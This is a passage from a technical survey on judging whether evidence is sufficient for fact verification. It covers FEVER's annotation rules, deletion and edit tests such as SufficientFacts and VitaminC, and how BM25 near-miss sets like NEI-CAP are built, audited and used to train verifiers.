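One objection to this definition is that support comes in degrees. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) takes this view of question answering and measures sufficiency as the probability that a particular model answers correctly from the evidence it has. The same evidence can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. The model's prior knowledge also affects this probability, whether or not the evidence is complete.

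A graded measure is useful for deciding whether to search further, but a verifier must still return a label, which requires a threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful a false SUPPORT is compared with another search. Let *p* be the probability of the claim given the evidence, *L* the loss from a false SUPPORT, and *a* the loss from answering NEI, which sends someone back to search. SUPPORT has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*L* < *a*, or *p* > 1 − *a*/*L*. If a false SUPPORT is 10 times as harmful as another search, the threshold is 0.90, and if it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.99.

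A threshold on *p* also isn't enough. The claim that Paris is in France is almost certain before anyone reads the evidence, so *p* would stay above 0.99 even if the evidence were unrelated. The definition says "taken alone" because the evidence itself has to supply the reason to believe the claim. By the model-dependent measure, passage B could be sufficient for a model that had memorised who designed the bridge, but someone checking whether passage B justifies a citation would want it judged insufficient.

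Another objection is that any threshold is a convention. This is true, and FEVER shows how much can depend on the wording. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true". In the appendix version, the test is whether they have "stronger reason" to believe the claim true or to believe it false. Read literally, that is a comparison, so any confidence above 50% would be enough.

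The annotation guideline told annotators to be cautious. In its example, the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the evidence is a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer and record producer. The sentence makes the claim less likely, since few Colombian singers are Canadian, but it does not rule the claim out, because a person can hold two citizenships. The guideline treats dual citizenship as a reasonable possibility, so the label is "not enough information" (NEI) unless there is more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship.

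FEVER's other rules also depend on whether one fact rules out another. A person has only one place of birth, so evidence of a different birthplace refutes a claim about where someone was born. A list of someone's jobs or films may be incomplete, so an article that calls someone an actor cannot refute the claim that they were a lawyer. The guidelines don't always follow this principle. They count "Water occurs artificially" as refuted by a sentence saying that water also occurs in nature, although both could be true.

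*LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopaedia articles written by a language model, has a stricter rule for its judge. A claim counts as refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with it, never because the evidence doesn't mention it. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction but made an exception for claims that evidence exists. For example, a review that found no trials bears directly on the claim that trials have proved a drug effective.

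These conventions can change the label on the Shakira example, but no sensible convention would make passage B count as support. So a verifier that gets borderline examples wrong may only be applying a different rule from the annotators, while errors on clear near misses are harder to excuse. People also find sufficiency hard to judge. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER examples, only four had the wrong label, but in more cases the label was right and the marked sentences were not enough to justify it.

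### Five common gaps

Near-miss evidence can lack different things. The examples below come from FEVER and two newer papers. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects citations that are on topic but too weak to support the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a made-up example about the founder of Acme to show how a claim can need several passages.

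| Gap | Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Atlantic Records originally released the album *Unison*. | The album originally came out on 2 April 1990. | Which company released it |
| Condition or quantity | Ebola's *R*₀ (the average number of people one case infects) is 2.0. | *R*₀ is typically around 1.5 to 2.0. | A reason to choose the top of the range |
| Population or time | A statement about patients with status epilepticus in general | A trial in children with one form of the condition | Anything about other patients |
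| Link in a chain | The founder of Acme was born in France. | Mira founded Acme. Mira was born in Alder. | That Alder is in France |
| Part of a compound claim | George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732. | Congress made Washington commander-in-chief in 1775. | The year of birth |

A search program that ranks passages by word overlap may well fail to find the missing link, "Alder is a city in France", because it shares only the word "France" with the claim. Passages about other French founders would rank above it.

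People can also overlook a gap in the evidence for a compound claim. FEVER's guidelines tell annotators that one sentence supports a whole claim about Washington, including his birth year. As printed, the sentence calls him a politician and soldier and gives the years of his presidency, but it doesn't give his birth year.

Authentic evidence can still leave a gap in time or place. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) describes a video of a real flood that somebody had attributed to a different city and year. The frames prove that a flood happened but can't show where or when. The paper labels 59 of its 195 short videos insufficient, even after adding evidence from the web.

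Missing conditions are easy to misjudge because so much of the other evidence matches the claim. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a model had to decide whether a text stated how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. The model answered on one run that the text gave only the band's total earnings for the year, and on another that the text explicitly gave the tour's earnings.

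Some claims keep the content of their evidence but state it more strongly. A passage might say that men *may* have been more susceptible to a plague, or that a drug and an illness are associated, while the claim drops the "may" or turns the association into a cause. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) treats this separately from widening the population or period a claim covers, because language models used as judges responded differently to the two. The models represented strength internally, but their verdicts did not reflect it.

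Whether there is a gap depends on how much text counts as the evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models answer clinical questions and attach quotations to each claim. The quotations only partly supported many of the claims. When a judge model could also search the sections that the answering model had read, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the missing evidence was in the source, but a reader who saw only the quotations would have been right to call them insufficient.

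### Changing one fact in the evidence

Researchers can test whether a verifier detects such details by changing one fact in the evidence while keeping the claim and the rest of the evidence fixed. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found many such changes in Wikipedia's edit history. Annotators examined about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. Where possible, they then wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another that the new sentence supports and the old one refutes.

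One of the edits used to build the VitaminC dataset changes the figure for worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that the Prius sold more than 5 million units, and the new one supports it. The claim repeats neither figure, in keeping with VitaminC's rule against reusing the evidence's words.

A verifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict for only 56% of these contrasting pairs, compared with 86% when its training data included VitaminC examples. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, so their overlap with the claim is almost the same. A model that relied on overlap would therefore tend to keep its verdict, but so would a model that based its verdict only on the claim's wording or on memory. The 56% result is consistent with either explanation.

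VitaminC, too, mainly tests whether models can tell support from refutation. Annotators used NEI only when an edit added or removed a fact and left nothing to contradict the claim, and about 14% of the 488,904 pairs have that label. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) extracted 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which the correct label changes only because a number in the evidence changes.

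### Deleting part of the evidence

Atanasova and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether verifiers notice insufficient evidence. They started with evidence that settled a claim and deleted part of it. To keep the text grammatical, they used a parser to find removable prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers consisting of nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers or dates. Where the evidence had several sentences, they also deleted whole sentences. One FEVER claim is that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001, but the date in the evidence is 1 October 2011. If the year is deleted, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

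Atanasova and colleagues trained three verifiers, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, on each of three datasets: FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. They tested only examples that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence. After the deletions, they chose 1,000 examples for which all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient, 1,000 for which all three switched to NEI, and 1,000 on which the models disagreed. (HoVer has no separate NEI label, so there the models had to answer "not supported".) Three crowd workers then judged each example without using outside knowledge. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The resulting test set is called SufficientFacts.

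| Verdict of the three models | Examples that annotators found insufficient |
|---|---|
| All three: still sufficient | 430 of 1,000 |
| Models disagreed | 823 of 1,000 |
| All three: insufficient | 972 of 1,000 |

When all three models classified evidence as insufficient, they were nearly always right. But in 43% of the cases where all three classified it as sufficient, the evidence lacked something necessary. They missed gaps most often when a whole sentence had been deleted. In HoVer, where each sentence is often a step in a chain of reasoning, annotators found the evidence insufficient in 156 of the 200 examples that all three models classified as sufficient after a sentence deletion. For deletions within a sentence, the figure was around 50 of 200 in each dataset.

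The type of deletion also mattered. The models detected the gap in only 21% of the cases where a necessary adverbial modifier was missing, compared with 63% for dates. For example, one FEVER claim says that Richard Rutowski *heavily* revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Deleting "heavily" from the evidence lowers its coverage of the claim only from 8/8 to 7/8, which is too small a change to show up as a gap in an overlap score. But deleting a year also removes just one word, so overlap alone can't explain why dates were so much easier. Perhaps the training data contained many claims with altered dates and few with altered adverbs.

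Atanasova and colleagues chose the examples based on how the models had responded, so these percentages are not the rates to expect in ordinary use.

Given no evidence at all, BERT still gave a decided verdict on 36% of the HoVer examples, so some of its failures came from the wording of the claim or from memory. For FEVER and VitaminC, the figure was below 4%. Another test replaced each claim's evidence with the evidence for another claim, chosen for having the most similar words. The models recognised this as insufficient 70% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Verifiers that equated overlap with support would have done much worse. The models seem to have been fairly good at rejecting evidence about something else, but much worse at noticing one missing detail in evidence about the right thing.

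Atanasova and colleagues then used the texts with deletions as training data. A shortened text became an NEI example for the model in training if the two other models both classified it as insufficient. They also took the sentence from the source document that shared the most words with the claim and used it alone as another NEI example. They then added the same sentence to the full evidence and kept the original label, so the model could not learn to predict NEI just because the sentence was present.

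After training, BERT's macro F1 on SufficientFacts rose from 59.5 to 67.2 for FEVER, from 58.2 to 75.0 for HoVer and from 58.5 to 72.9 for VitaminC. Scores on the ordinary test sets rose by less than 3 points, so those tests had barely revealed the weakness. The examples that the models labelled NEI also had higher average overlap with their claims, up from 61% to 68% in HoVer and from 63% to 65% in FEVER. We would expect this increase if the models had previously treated high overlap as a sign that evidence was sufficient, although the averages can't prove that they did.

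### Later tests

The three models are now outdated, but SufficientFacts is still used. Annotators judged 2,225 of its 3,000 examples insufficient, so a model that always answered NEI would get an F1 of about 0.85 on the NEI label on a test set with the same proportions. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) reports 0.908 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which is only about 0.06 higher.

The closest counterpart for large language models is the experiment by Deng and colleagues, who deleted the sentences that a model had cited and asked it again. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini kept about 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and then 2%. On SciFact, GPT-4o-mini kept 37% after the first deletion and 1% after the fourth. FEVER's claims concern popular Wikipedia subjects that a model is likely to have memorised, so memory is a better explanation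 than overlap for the persistent errors there. The steeper fall on SciFact may also have occurred because a scientific abstract has little text left after four deletions.

Training on deletions helped again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned this way on FEVER alone, also learned to withdraw its verdict on SciFact and on climate claims. It lost more than 90% of its accuracy after the first deletion, as it should. But with the evidence intact, its accuracy on the climate claims was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Models can also judge complete evidence insufficient. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the evidence was complete for 33 of the 34 claims that a system wrongly labelled NEI (not enough information).

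*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested an agent that searches for answers to questions and, like Atanasova and colleagues, varied the kind of change made to the evidence. The agent responded correctly 92% of the time when the edit only paraphrased the evidence, but 69% of the time when the edit deleted a necessary fact or changed a relation, scope or value. In one example, the edited evidence names the founder of a museum but no longer gives her birthplace. An agent trained by a different method still named the city where she was born, citing the sentence about the museum's founding.

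Wang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by changing the claim instead of the evidence. Each of their 198 pairs has a claim that the cited passage supports and a slightly stronger one that it doesn't, such as "may help" and "will help". A good judge should score the supported claim higher. The test checks only that order, which avoids the threshold problem.

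| Judge | Pairs in the wrong order or tied |
|---|---|
| Overlap of words | 32.8% |
| Overlap of names | 36.4% |
| Four language models, asked whether the citation supports the claim | 47.2% |
| The same models, asked whether the claim is stronger than the evidence | 24.5% |

The language models seem to do worse than counting words because of how they had to answer. They could choose only "fully supported", "partially supported" or a label worth zero, so they often gave both claims the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Word counts rarely tie, and the stronger claim often contains a word that the passage lacks. So 47.2% is not a false support rate, because a judge that rejected both claims would also fail.

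The improvement from the second question was just as large when the prompt did not list the kinds of exaggeration in the test, while a prompt with irrelevant criteria brought no improvement. The models evidently could detect many of these gaps but didn't treat them as important when asked only about support.

Relations were the easiest for them, and times, numbers and expressions of uncertainty were harder. The task differs from the one in SufficientFacts, where the result for dates looks like the reverse. When the claim has a date and the evidence has none, the gap can be found by checking the claim's date against the evidence. In Wang and colleagues' pairs, the evidence has the date and the claim omits it, making an old finding seem current, so the claim has no date to check.

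### Evidence that may not exist

All these tests use claims that some text can settle. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, questioned whether that is typical of real misinformation. One of their examples is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers looked into it, no source would have had a reason to report that vaccine production would *not* kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false premise that the vaccines use squalene, which comes from sharks.

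A document's text alone may not be enough to refute a claim. A document showing that the vaccines contain no squalene doesn't rule out that they endanger sharks in some other way. It becomes decisive once we know that squalene was the only basis for the claim. Similarly, a report of Dutch protests against gas extraction refutes the claim that people were protesting against COVID-19 measures only if both are about the same protest.

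Glockner and colleagues examined how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 claims. In 20 cases, the fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49, they had to trace the claim to its source, and then showed either that the source didn't support the claim or that the source wasn't credible, for example because it was a satirical article. The classification involves some judgement, since fact-checkers often combine methods.

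Most datasets assume that evidence contradicting the false claims exists. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets, checking whether the evidence was sufficient to refute the false claims and whether it was free of material from articles in which fact-checkers had already refuted them. None of the ten datasets with real misinformation met both conditions. Two had sufficient evidence that came from fact-checking articles, five had independent but insufficient evidence, and three met neither condition. In the other six, including SciFact, people or programs had produced the false claims by altering or rephrasing existing text, so contradicting evidence is much more likely to exist.

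NEI can therefore be the right label for a new rumour even after a perfect search. But in five of the 75 cases, fact-checkers rejected the claim because no trustworthy evidence supported it, which would not count as a refutation under FEVER's rules.

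## How a BM25 near-miss set is built and checked

FEVER's NEI claims come without evidence, so anyone training a verifier on the 35,639 NEI claims in its training set first has to choose text to pair with each.

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of choosing a sentence to pair with an NEI claim. They took one either at random from anywhere in Wikipedia or from the page that their search program ranked highest for the claim. The program used TF-IDF, which, like the later BM25, gives rare words more weight. If the Harlow claim had been an NEI claim, random sampling might have paired it with a sentence about a Peruvian frog, while the search would probably have led to the article on the bridge.

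They trained two verifiers each way. One was a small network that used word counts and a similarity score, and the other was an attention model, which compares individual words of the claim with words of the evidence. The table gives their accuracy in percent on FEVER's development set.

| Verifier | Text for NEI training claims | With annotated evidence | After a real search | After a real search, correct evidence required |
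|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count network | Nearest page | 65.1 | 41.9 | 19.0 |
| Word-count network | Random | 73.8 | 40.6 | 19.4 |
| Attention model | Nearest page | 80.8 | 52.1 | 32.6 |
| Attention model | Random | 88.0 | 50.4 | 23.5 |

Random sampling looks better by 7 to 9 points when the SUPPORT and REFUTE claims are tested with their annotated evidence. This is probably because the NEI claims in that test were again paired with sampled text, so a model trained on random sentences only had to detect that the evidence was about something else. When the evidence comes from a real search, every claim is paired with text on its own subject, and the advantage disappears.

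The attention model scored 9 points higher with nearest-page sampling than with random sampling when a SUPPORT or REFUTE label also needed correct evidence. Both versions received the same retrieved sentences, so the difference must come from the labels they predicted. With random sampling, more of the model's correct answers were SUPPORT or REFUTE verdicts on sentences that did not justify them. Thorne and colleagues also found that random sampling lowered NEI recall, because the model took related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation. The word-count network did about equally badly with both sampling methods.

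FEVER's NEI label covers all of Wikipedia, so no sentence there should be enough to support or refute an NEI claim, unless the annotators missed something. SciFact's label covers only one abstract, so pairing a claim with a new abstract creates a pair that perhaps nobody has read. *SciFact-Open* (2022), which extends SciFact to a larger collection, labels every abstract NEI unless it is known to contain evidence. A near-miss set built by search starts from the same assumption, which is most likely to be wrong for the abstracts that the search ranks highest.

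### From a claim to a near miss

Qiu and colleagues built their near misses mainly from SciFact, as part of a protocol called NEI-CAP for testing verifiers on several kinds of insufficient evidence. The procedure amounts to six steps:

1. Use the claim as a search query.
2. Rank the passages in the collection with BM25.
3. Exclude passages that support or refute the claim.
4. Keep the remaining passages that have high overlap with the claim.
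5. Have two people judge each pair without knowing how it was made.
6. Put all the variants of a claim in the same part of the data (training, development or test).

Qiu and colleagues describe the first four steps in a single sentence, which mentions BM25 retrieval and a filter that keeps "high-overlap but insufficient evidence". They presumably use the claim as the query, but they don't say so. They also don't explain how the filter identifies a passage that settles the claim, though SciFact's existing annotations are the obvious source for this. They give no numerical threshold for high overlap and no cut-off rank. Because the paper does not include the promised data, another team could follow the general method but could not rebuild the same set from the description.

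To illustrate each step with the Harlow claim, suppose the search finds six of the invented passages from earlier sections and the filter requires coverage of at least 0.50 (also an invented figure).

| Passage | BM25 | Coverage | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow & Sons designed a trophy for Ada Brandt, the bridge champion | 37.2 | 1.00 | Kept |
| C: Voss designed the bridge, not Brandt | 37.2 | 1.00 | Excluded, refutes the claim |
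| B: Brandt spoke at the opening | 33.1 | 1.00 | Kept |
| Brandt designed the tunnel and spoke at the bridge's opening | 32.2 | 1.00 | Kept |
| A: Brandt drew the plans | 31.8 | 0.80 | Excluded, supports the claim |
| The crossing at Harlow has two lanes | 9.5 | 0.20 | Dropped, low overlap |

The annotators receive three passages and should find all of them insufficient. The trophy sentence is still a poor test, because a verifier could reject it just for being about something else. Passage B and the tunnel sentence are better tests.

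Exclusion is the step most likely to go wrong. "Ada Brandt was the architect of Harlow's only river crossing" has a coverage of 0.60 and supports the claim. If nobody had annotated that sentence, a filter based on existing annotations would keep it and label it NEI. A verifier that correctly answered SUPPORT would then be marked wrong. A stricter overlap threshold would remove this sentence, but not supporting passages that repeat the claim's words.

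People therefore have to read the pairs. In the NEI-CAP audit, two annotators independently chose from five labels: truly insufficient, actually supported, actually contradicted, ambiguous, and invalid or unreadable. Their materials omitted the original label, any model's prediction and the method that produced the pair. An annotator who knew a passage came from a set of near misses might expect it to be insufficient and read it less carefully.

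Keeping a claim's variants in the same part of the data prevents a model from being able to get a test example right by remembering the claim from training. For example, if the Harlow claim appeared in the training set with a random sentence and in the test set with passage B, the label would be NEI both times. Qiu and colleagues gave each claim, or pair of claim and document, a group identifier and found no group in more than one part of the data. The same abstract can still occur in several parts, because one scientific paper may be relevant to several claims.

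### Other ways to make insufficient evidence

BM25 near misses are one of several constructions in NEI-CAP. The others differ in how closely the text relates to the claim, and each can contain cues unrelated to sufficiency. The Harlow examples here are invented too.

| Construction | Text paired with the claim | Harlow example | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed or empty marker | "No evidence" | The marker itself |
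| Random irrelevant | Evidence from an unrelated claim or document | A paragraph about a Peruvian frog | A different topic |
| Position-biased | Text outside the rationale, from a predictable place in a document | The opening sentence of an article on the bridge | Where the sentence comes from |
| Cited non-rationale | Text from a document cited for the claim, but not the rationale | A chapter on the bridge's steelwork | The type of source |
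| Same-document | Text outside the rationale, from the document that contains it | "The bridge has two lanes", from the article that includes passage A | Length and style |

The main test set has five versions, one for each construction except same-document. Each version contains 76 SUPPORT, 40 REFUTE and 61 NEI pairs. Only the text of the NEI pairs changes, so a difference in scores between versions can't come from a different mix of labels. Same-document examples belong to a separate test, which gives a verifier the same claim twice, once with its real evidence and once with an insufficient sentence. For HoVer, Qiu and colleagues removed one of the facts a claim needs, but nobody checked whether the remaining text was insufficient.

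They also measured surface features of the constructed evidence. The row for BM25 and cited examples includes only the ones that annotators later confirmed as both insufficient and hard.

| Construction | Examples | Average sentences | Average tokens | Coverage | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and cited, confirmed | 195 | 11.5 | 217 | 0.483 | 0.053 |
| Same-document, confirmed | 114 | 1.0 | 24 | 0.233 | 0.098 |
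| Random irrelevant | 61 | 9.7 | 182 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| Placeholder | 61 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The BM25 and cited examples are about twice as close to their claims as the same-document examples when measured by coverage, but only about half as close when measured by Jaccard similarity. The two results differ because BM25 and cited examples are usually about as long as a whole abstract, while same-document examples are mostly single sentences.

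The averages give a rough estimate of how many distinct words each text has. A BM25 or cited example shares 6.24 words with its claim on average, so a coverage of 0.483 implies a claim of about 13 distinct words. A Jaccard similarity of 0.053 implies about 118 distinct words in the claim and evidence together, so the evidence has about 111. Even if the evidence contained every word of the claim, the Jaccard similarity would be only 13/111, or about 0.12. A same-document sentence shares fewer words with its claim, 3.06 on average, but the two texts together have only about 31 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is about 3.06/31, or 0.10.

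Coverage instead favours long texts, which helps the BM25 and cited examples. Neither measure therefore allows a fair comparison between an abstract and a sentence.

Length also makes the constructions easy to tell apart. A simple classifier given only the number of sentences, length, overlap and coverage separated same-document examples from the confirmed BM25 and cited ones with 99.7% accuracy. All of these examples were insufficient, so the classifier learned nothing about sufficiency. A verifier could learn the same difference in training and use it as a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues tried to compare examples matched for length and coverage but had too few to reach a conclusion.

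Comparing near misses with the SUPPORT and REFUTE evidence is more important for judging whether they test overlap. Qiu and colleagues publish averages for each version of the test set that combine all three labels. The SUPPORT and REFUTE pairs are the same in each version, so subtracting them gives approximate figures for each kind of NEI evidence.

| Evidence in the test set | Average tokens | Coverage |
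|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT and REFUTE | 265 | 0.67 |
| BM25 near-miss | 225 | 0.54 |
| Cited non-rationale | 212 | 0.43 |
| Random irrelevant | 182 | 0.09 |
| Position-biased | 22 | 0.17 |
| Placeholder | 2 | 0.005 |

BM25 near misses come closest to the real evidence in coverage, but their coverage is still about 0.13 lower. Overlap therefore remains somewhat useful as a cue in this test, unlike in HANS, where it is equally high for every example. A verifier that relied on overlap would make fewer mistakes here than on near misses with exactly the same coverage as the real evidence. Position-biased evidence can be recognized even more simply by its length, which is less than a tenth that of the SUPPORT and REFUTE evidence.

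### What the annotators found

The annotators checked 250 candidate examples, drawn from both the BM25 and the cited constructions. In 223 of them (89.2%), the evidence was insufficient, as labeled. The other 27 (10.8%) were mislabeled, with evidence that supported the claim in 14 cases and refuted it in 13. The annotators found no ambiguous or invalid examples. The 95% interval for the error rate is 7.2% to 14.8%.

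These errors, which Qiu and colleagues call contamination, limit the score even a perfect verifier could get. On an unchecked test set with the same error rate, a verifier that judged every pair correctly would get an NEI recall of 0.892, with an apparent false support rate of 5.6% and an apparent false refute rate of 5.2%. Small differences between good verifiers on unchecked near misses therefore don't mean much, but contamination on this scale could not explain a very large failure.

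The same-document examples had a lower error rate. Only 4 of 122 (3.3%) supported or refuted the claim or were otherwise unusable. One likely reason is that SciFact's annotators had already read those abstracts to pick out the rationale, so a sentence they passed over was less likely to support or refute the claim. A BM25 search, by contrast, can find an abstract that nobody has compared with the claim. Qiu and colleagues report one error rate for BM25 and cited examples together, so their figures don't show whether the BM25 examples were worse.

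The annotators agreed on whether an example was valid in 94.8% of cases. Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.743. The adjustment matters because most of the examples were valid. Two people who each called 89% of them valid at random would agree about 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of the time. The annotators closed roughly three quarters of the gap between 80% and perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ (0.948 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.74

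They agreed much less about *why* evidence was insufficient. For the 215 examples that both had independently labelled insufficient, they chose the same subtype only 54.9% of the time (κ = 0.363). In 82 of the 97 disagreements, the two subtypes both counted as hard or both counted as not hard, so agreement on hard versus not hard was 93.0% (κ = 0.714).

After the annotators had settled their disagreements together, 195 of the 223 valid examples counted as hard. Nearly all of the other 28 were unrelated to the claim's topic, like the trophy sentence. The hard examples fall into three subtypes:

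| Subtype | BM25 and cited | Same-document |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly on topic | 62 (32%) | 50 (44%) |
| Near miss | 102 (52%) | 49 (43%) |
| Partial evidence | 31 (16%) | 15 (13%) |

"Near miss" is a loose label here, since nearly a third of the confirmed hard BM25 and cited examples are only broadly on topic. For the Harlow claim, such an example might be a passage about how engineers built bridges in the 1920s. That passage is easier to reject than one that discusses this bridge and this engineer but doesn't say who designed the bridge. Of the original 250 candidates, 133 (53%) ended up as near misses or partial evidence. These counts are only approximate because the annotators often disagreed about subtypes. They also can't show how common each subtype is in ordinary search results, because Qiu and colleagues selected the candidates for being hard.

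The checked test set contains only 54 of the 195 examples, those from the test part of the data. Each example accounts for almost 2 percentage points of a verifier's accuracy. If a verifier labelled half of them correctly, the 95% interval would extend about 13 points in each direction. The set can therefore distinguish a verifier that nearly always fails from one that usually succeeds, but it is too small to rank similar verifiers or compare subtypes. Two annotators can also make the same mistake, particularly with scientific abstracts that support a claim only by implication.

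### Near misses in search training

Before NEI-CAP, researchers were already using BM25 to find misleading passages, mainly to train search models. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained a model that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. Training requires, for each question, a passage that answers it and others, called negatives, that don't. Negatives that BM25 ranks highly are useful because the model can't reject them just for sharing too few words with the question.

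When the model was trained with 31 ordinary negatives per question, all passages that answered other questions, its top five results included an answer for 52.1% of the development questions. Adding one BM25 negative for each question in the training batch raised this to 65.0%, and adding a second did not help further.

Karpukhin and colleagues excluded passages that answered the question by discarding any that contained the answer string. This would not work well for claims. If the question is "Who designed the Harlow Bridge?" and the answer is "Ada Brandt", the rule discards passage B because it contains that name, but passage B is the kind of near miss that a test of verifiers should include. The rule could also keep a passage that gives the answer in a different form, such as "A. M. Brandt".

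Many questions have no short answer to search for, so their negatives may include many correct passages. Qu, Ding and colleagues found this in *RocketQA* (2020) using MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages in which annotators had marked only 1.1 correct passages per question on average. They read the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. That figure doesn't carry over directly to near-miss sets for claims, because a highly relevant passage may still be insufficient, and the passages they read came from a trained search model rather than BM25.

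The unmarked passages harmed training. Qu and colleagues scored search quality from 0 to 100 by how high the first correct passage ranked. Adding top-ranked passages as negatives without checking them lowered the score from 33.3 to 26.0. They then used a slower, more accurate model that read each question and passage together, and kept only the passages it confidently rejected. The score rose to 36.4.

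This kind of filter is less suitable for building a *test* set. It removes real answers, but also passages that the filtering model mistakes for answers. Those passages are the most deceptive near misses, so the filtered set would be cleaner but also easier, especially for models similar to the filter.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, looked for the same problem in search training data, including data made from FEVER. They used GPT-4o-mini to flag likely errors and GPT-4o to check them. They found at least one wrongly labelled negative for 3,577 of 29,096 FEVER claims (12%), compared with 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO questions (67%). FEVER's rate is probably lower because its annotators were asked to find evidence, while those for MS MARCO saw only a few passages per question.

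The 12% can't be compared with the 10.8% in the NEI-CAP audit, because each FEVER claim had about 20 negatives and one error was enough for the claim to count. The error rate per passage must therefore be much lower, although GPT-4o judged relevance rather than sufficiency and could have missed some errors. Thakur and colleagues also had people assess 670 question-negative pairs. GPT-4o agreed with these assessors considerably more often than GPT-4o-mini did, so the choice of judge affects how much contamination a check will find.

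### Retrieved or written by people

People can also write near misses instead of searching for them. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions for SQuAD, a test in which a model reads a paragraph and answers questions about it. The new questions seemed answerable from their paragraphs but weren't. One paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, but a careless reader might answer with the name of the act.

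Rajpurkar and colleagues compared the resulting dataset, SQuAD 2.0, with two automatic methods. One paired an existing question with another paragraph from the same article, chosen by TF-IDF. The other edited questions by rule, replacing names, numbers and other words. They trained and tested three models on each version. The best model's F1, which here also gave credit for declining to answer, was as follows:

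| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 89.6 |
| Paragraphs retrieved with TF-IDF | 83.0 |
| Written by crowdworkers | 67.6 |

So the retrieved examples were much easier than the written ones, at least for models of that time. Rajpurkar and colleagues noticed that the retrieved paragraphs often had little to do with the question, because the search covered only one article. Searching a larger collection can find closer matches, but the 62 examples in NEI-CAP that are only broadly on topic suggest that it doesn't fully solve the problem.

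Written examples also need checking. In a sample of 100, 7% of the supposedly unanswerable questions had an answer in the paragraph, not far below the 10.8% for BM25 and cited evidence. Writers also tend to make the same few kinds of change. About half of the sample involved an added or removed negation, an antonym, or a swapped name, number or date. A model could learn to look for these changes, which may not resemble the gaps in ordinary search results. Retrieved near misses use text that nobody wrote to mislead a model.

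Retrieved examples also added little as extra training data for a stronger model. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), BERT started with an F1 of 77.4 on SQuAD 2.0. Additional training on TF-IDF examples raised it by 0.4 points, compared with 1.1 for rule-based edits and 1.9 for questions that another model generated from the answerable question and its paragraph. These results measure how well each kind of example prepares a model for questions written by people. A verifier that works with a search program needs to recognise insufficient search results, and checked BM25 near misses may prepare it better for that, even if they are easier.

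## What trained verifiers learn from different kinds of insufficient evidence

To find out what a verifier learns from near misses, Qiu and colleagues trained the same model five times, changing only the text paired with the NEI claims. They then tested each verifier on all five versions of the test set.

Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which set the starting point for training, and averaged the results. The table gives the NEI-F1. Rows show the kind of NEI text used in training, and columns show the kind used in the test.

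| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random irrelevant | Cited non-rationale | BM25 near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.294 | 0.445 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.508 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.561 | 0.675 |

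Each test has 61 NEI pairs out of 177, so a verifier that always predicted NEI would score 0.51. The verifier trained on cited text scores no higher than that on BM25 near misses.

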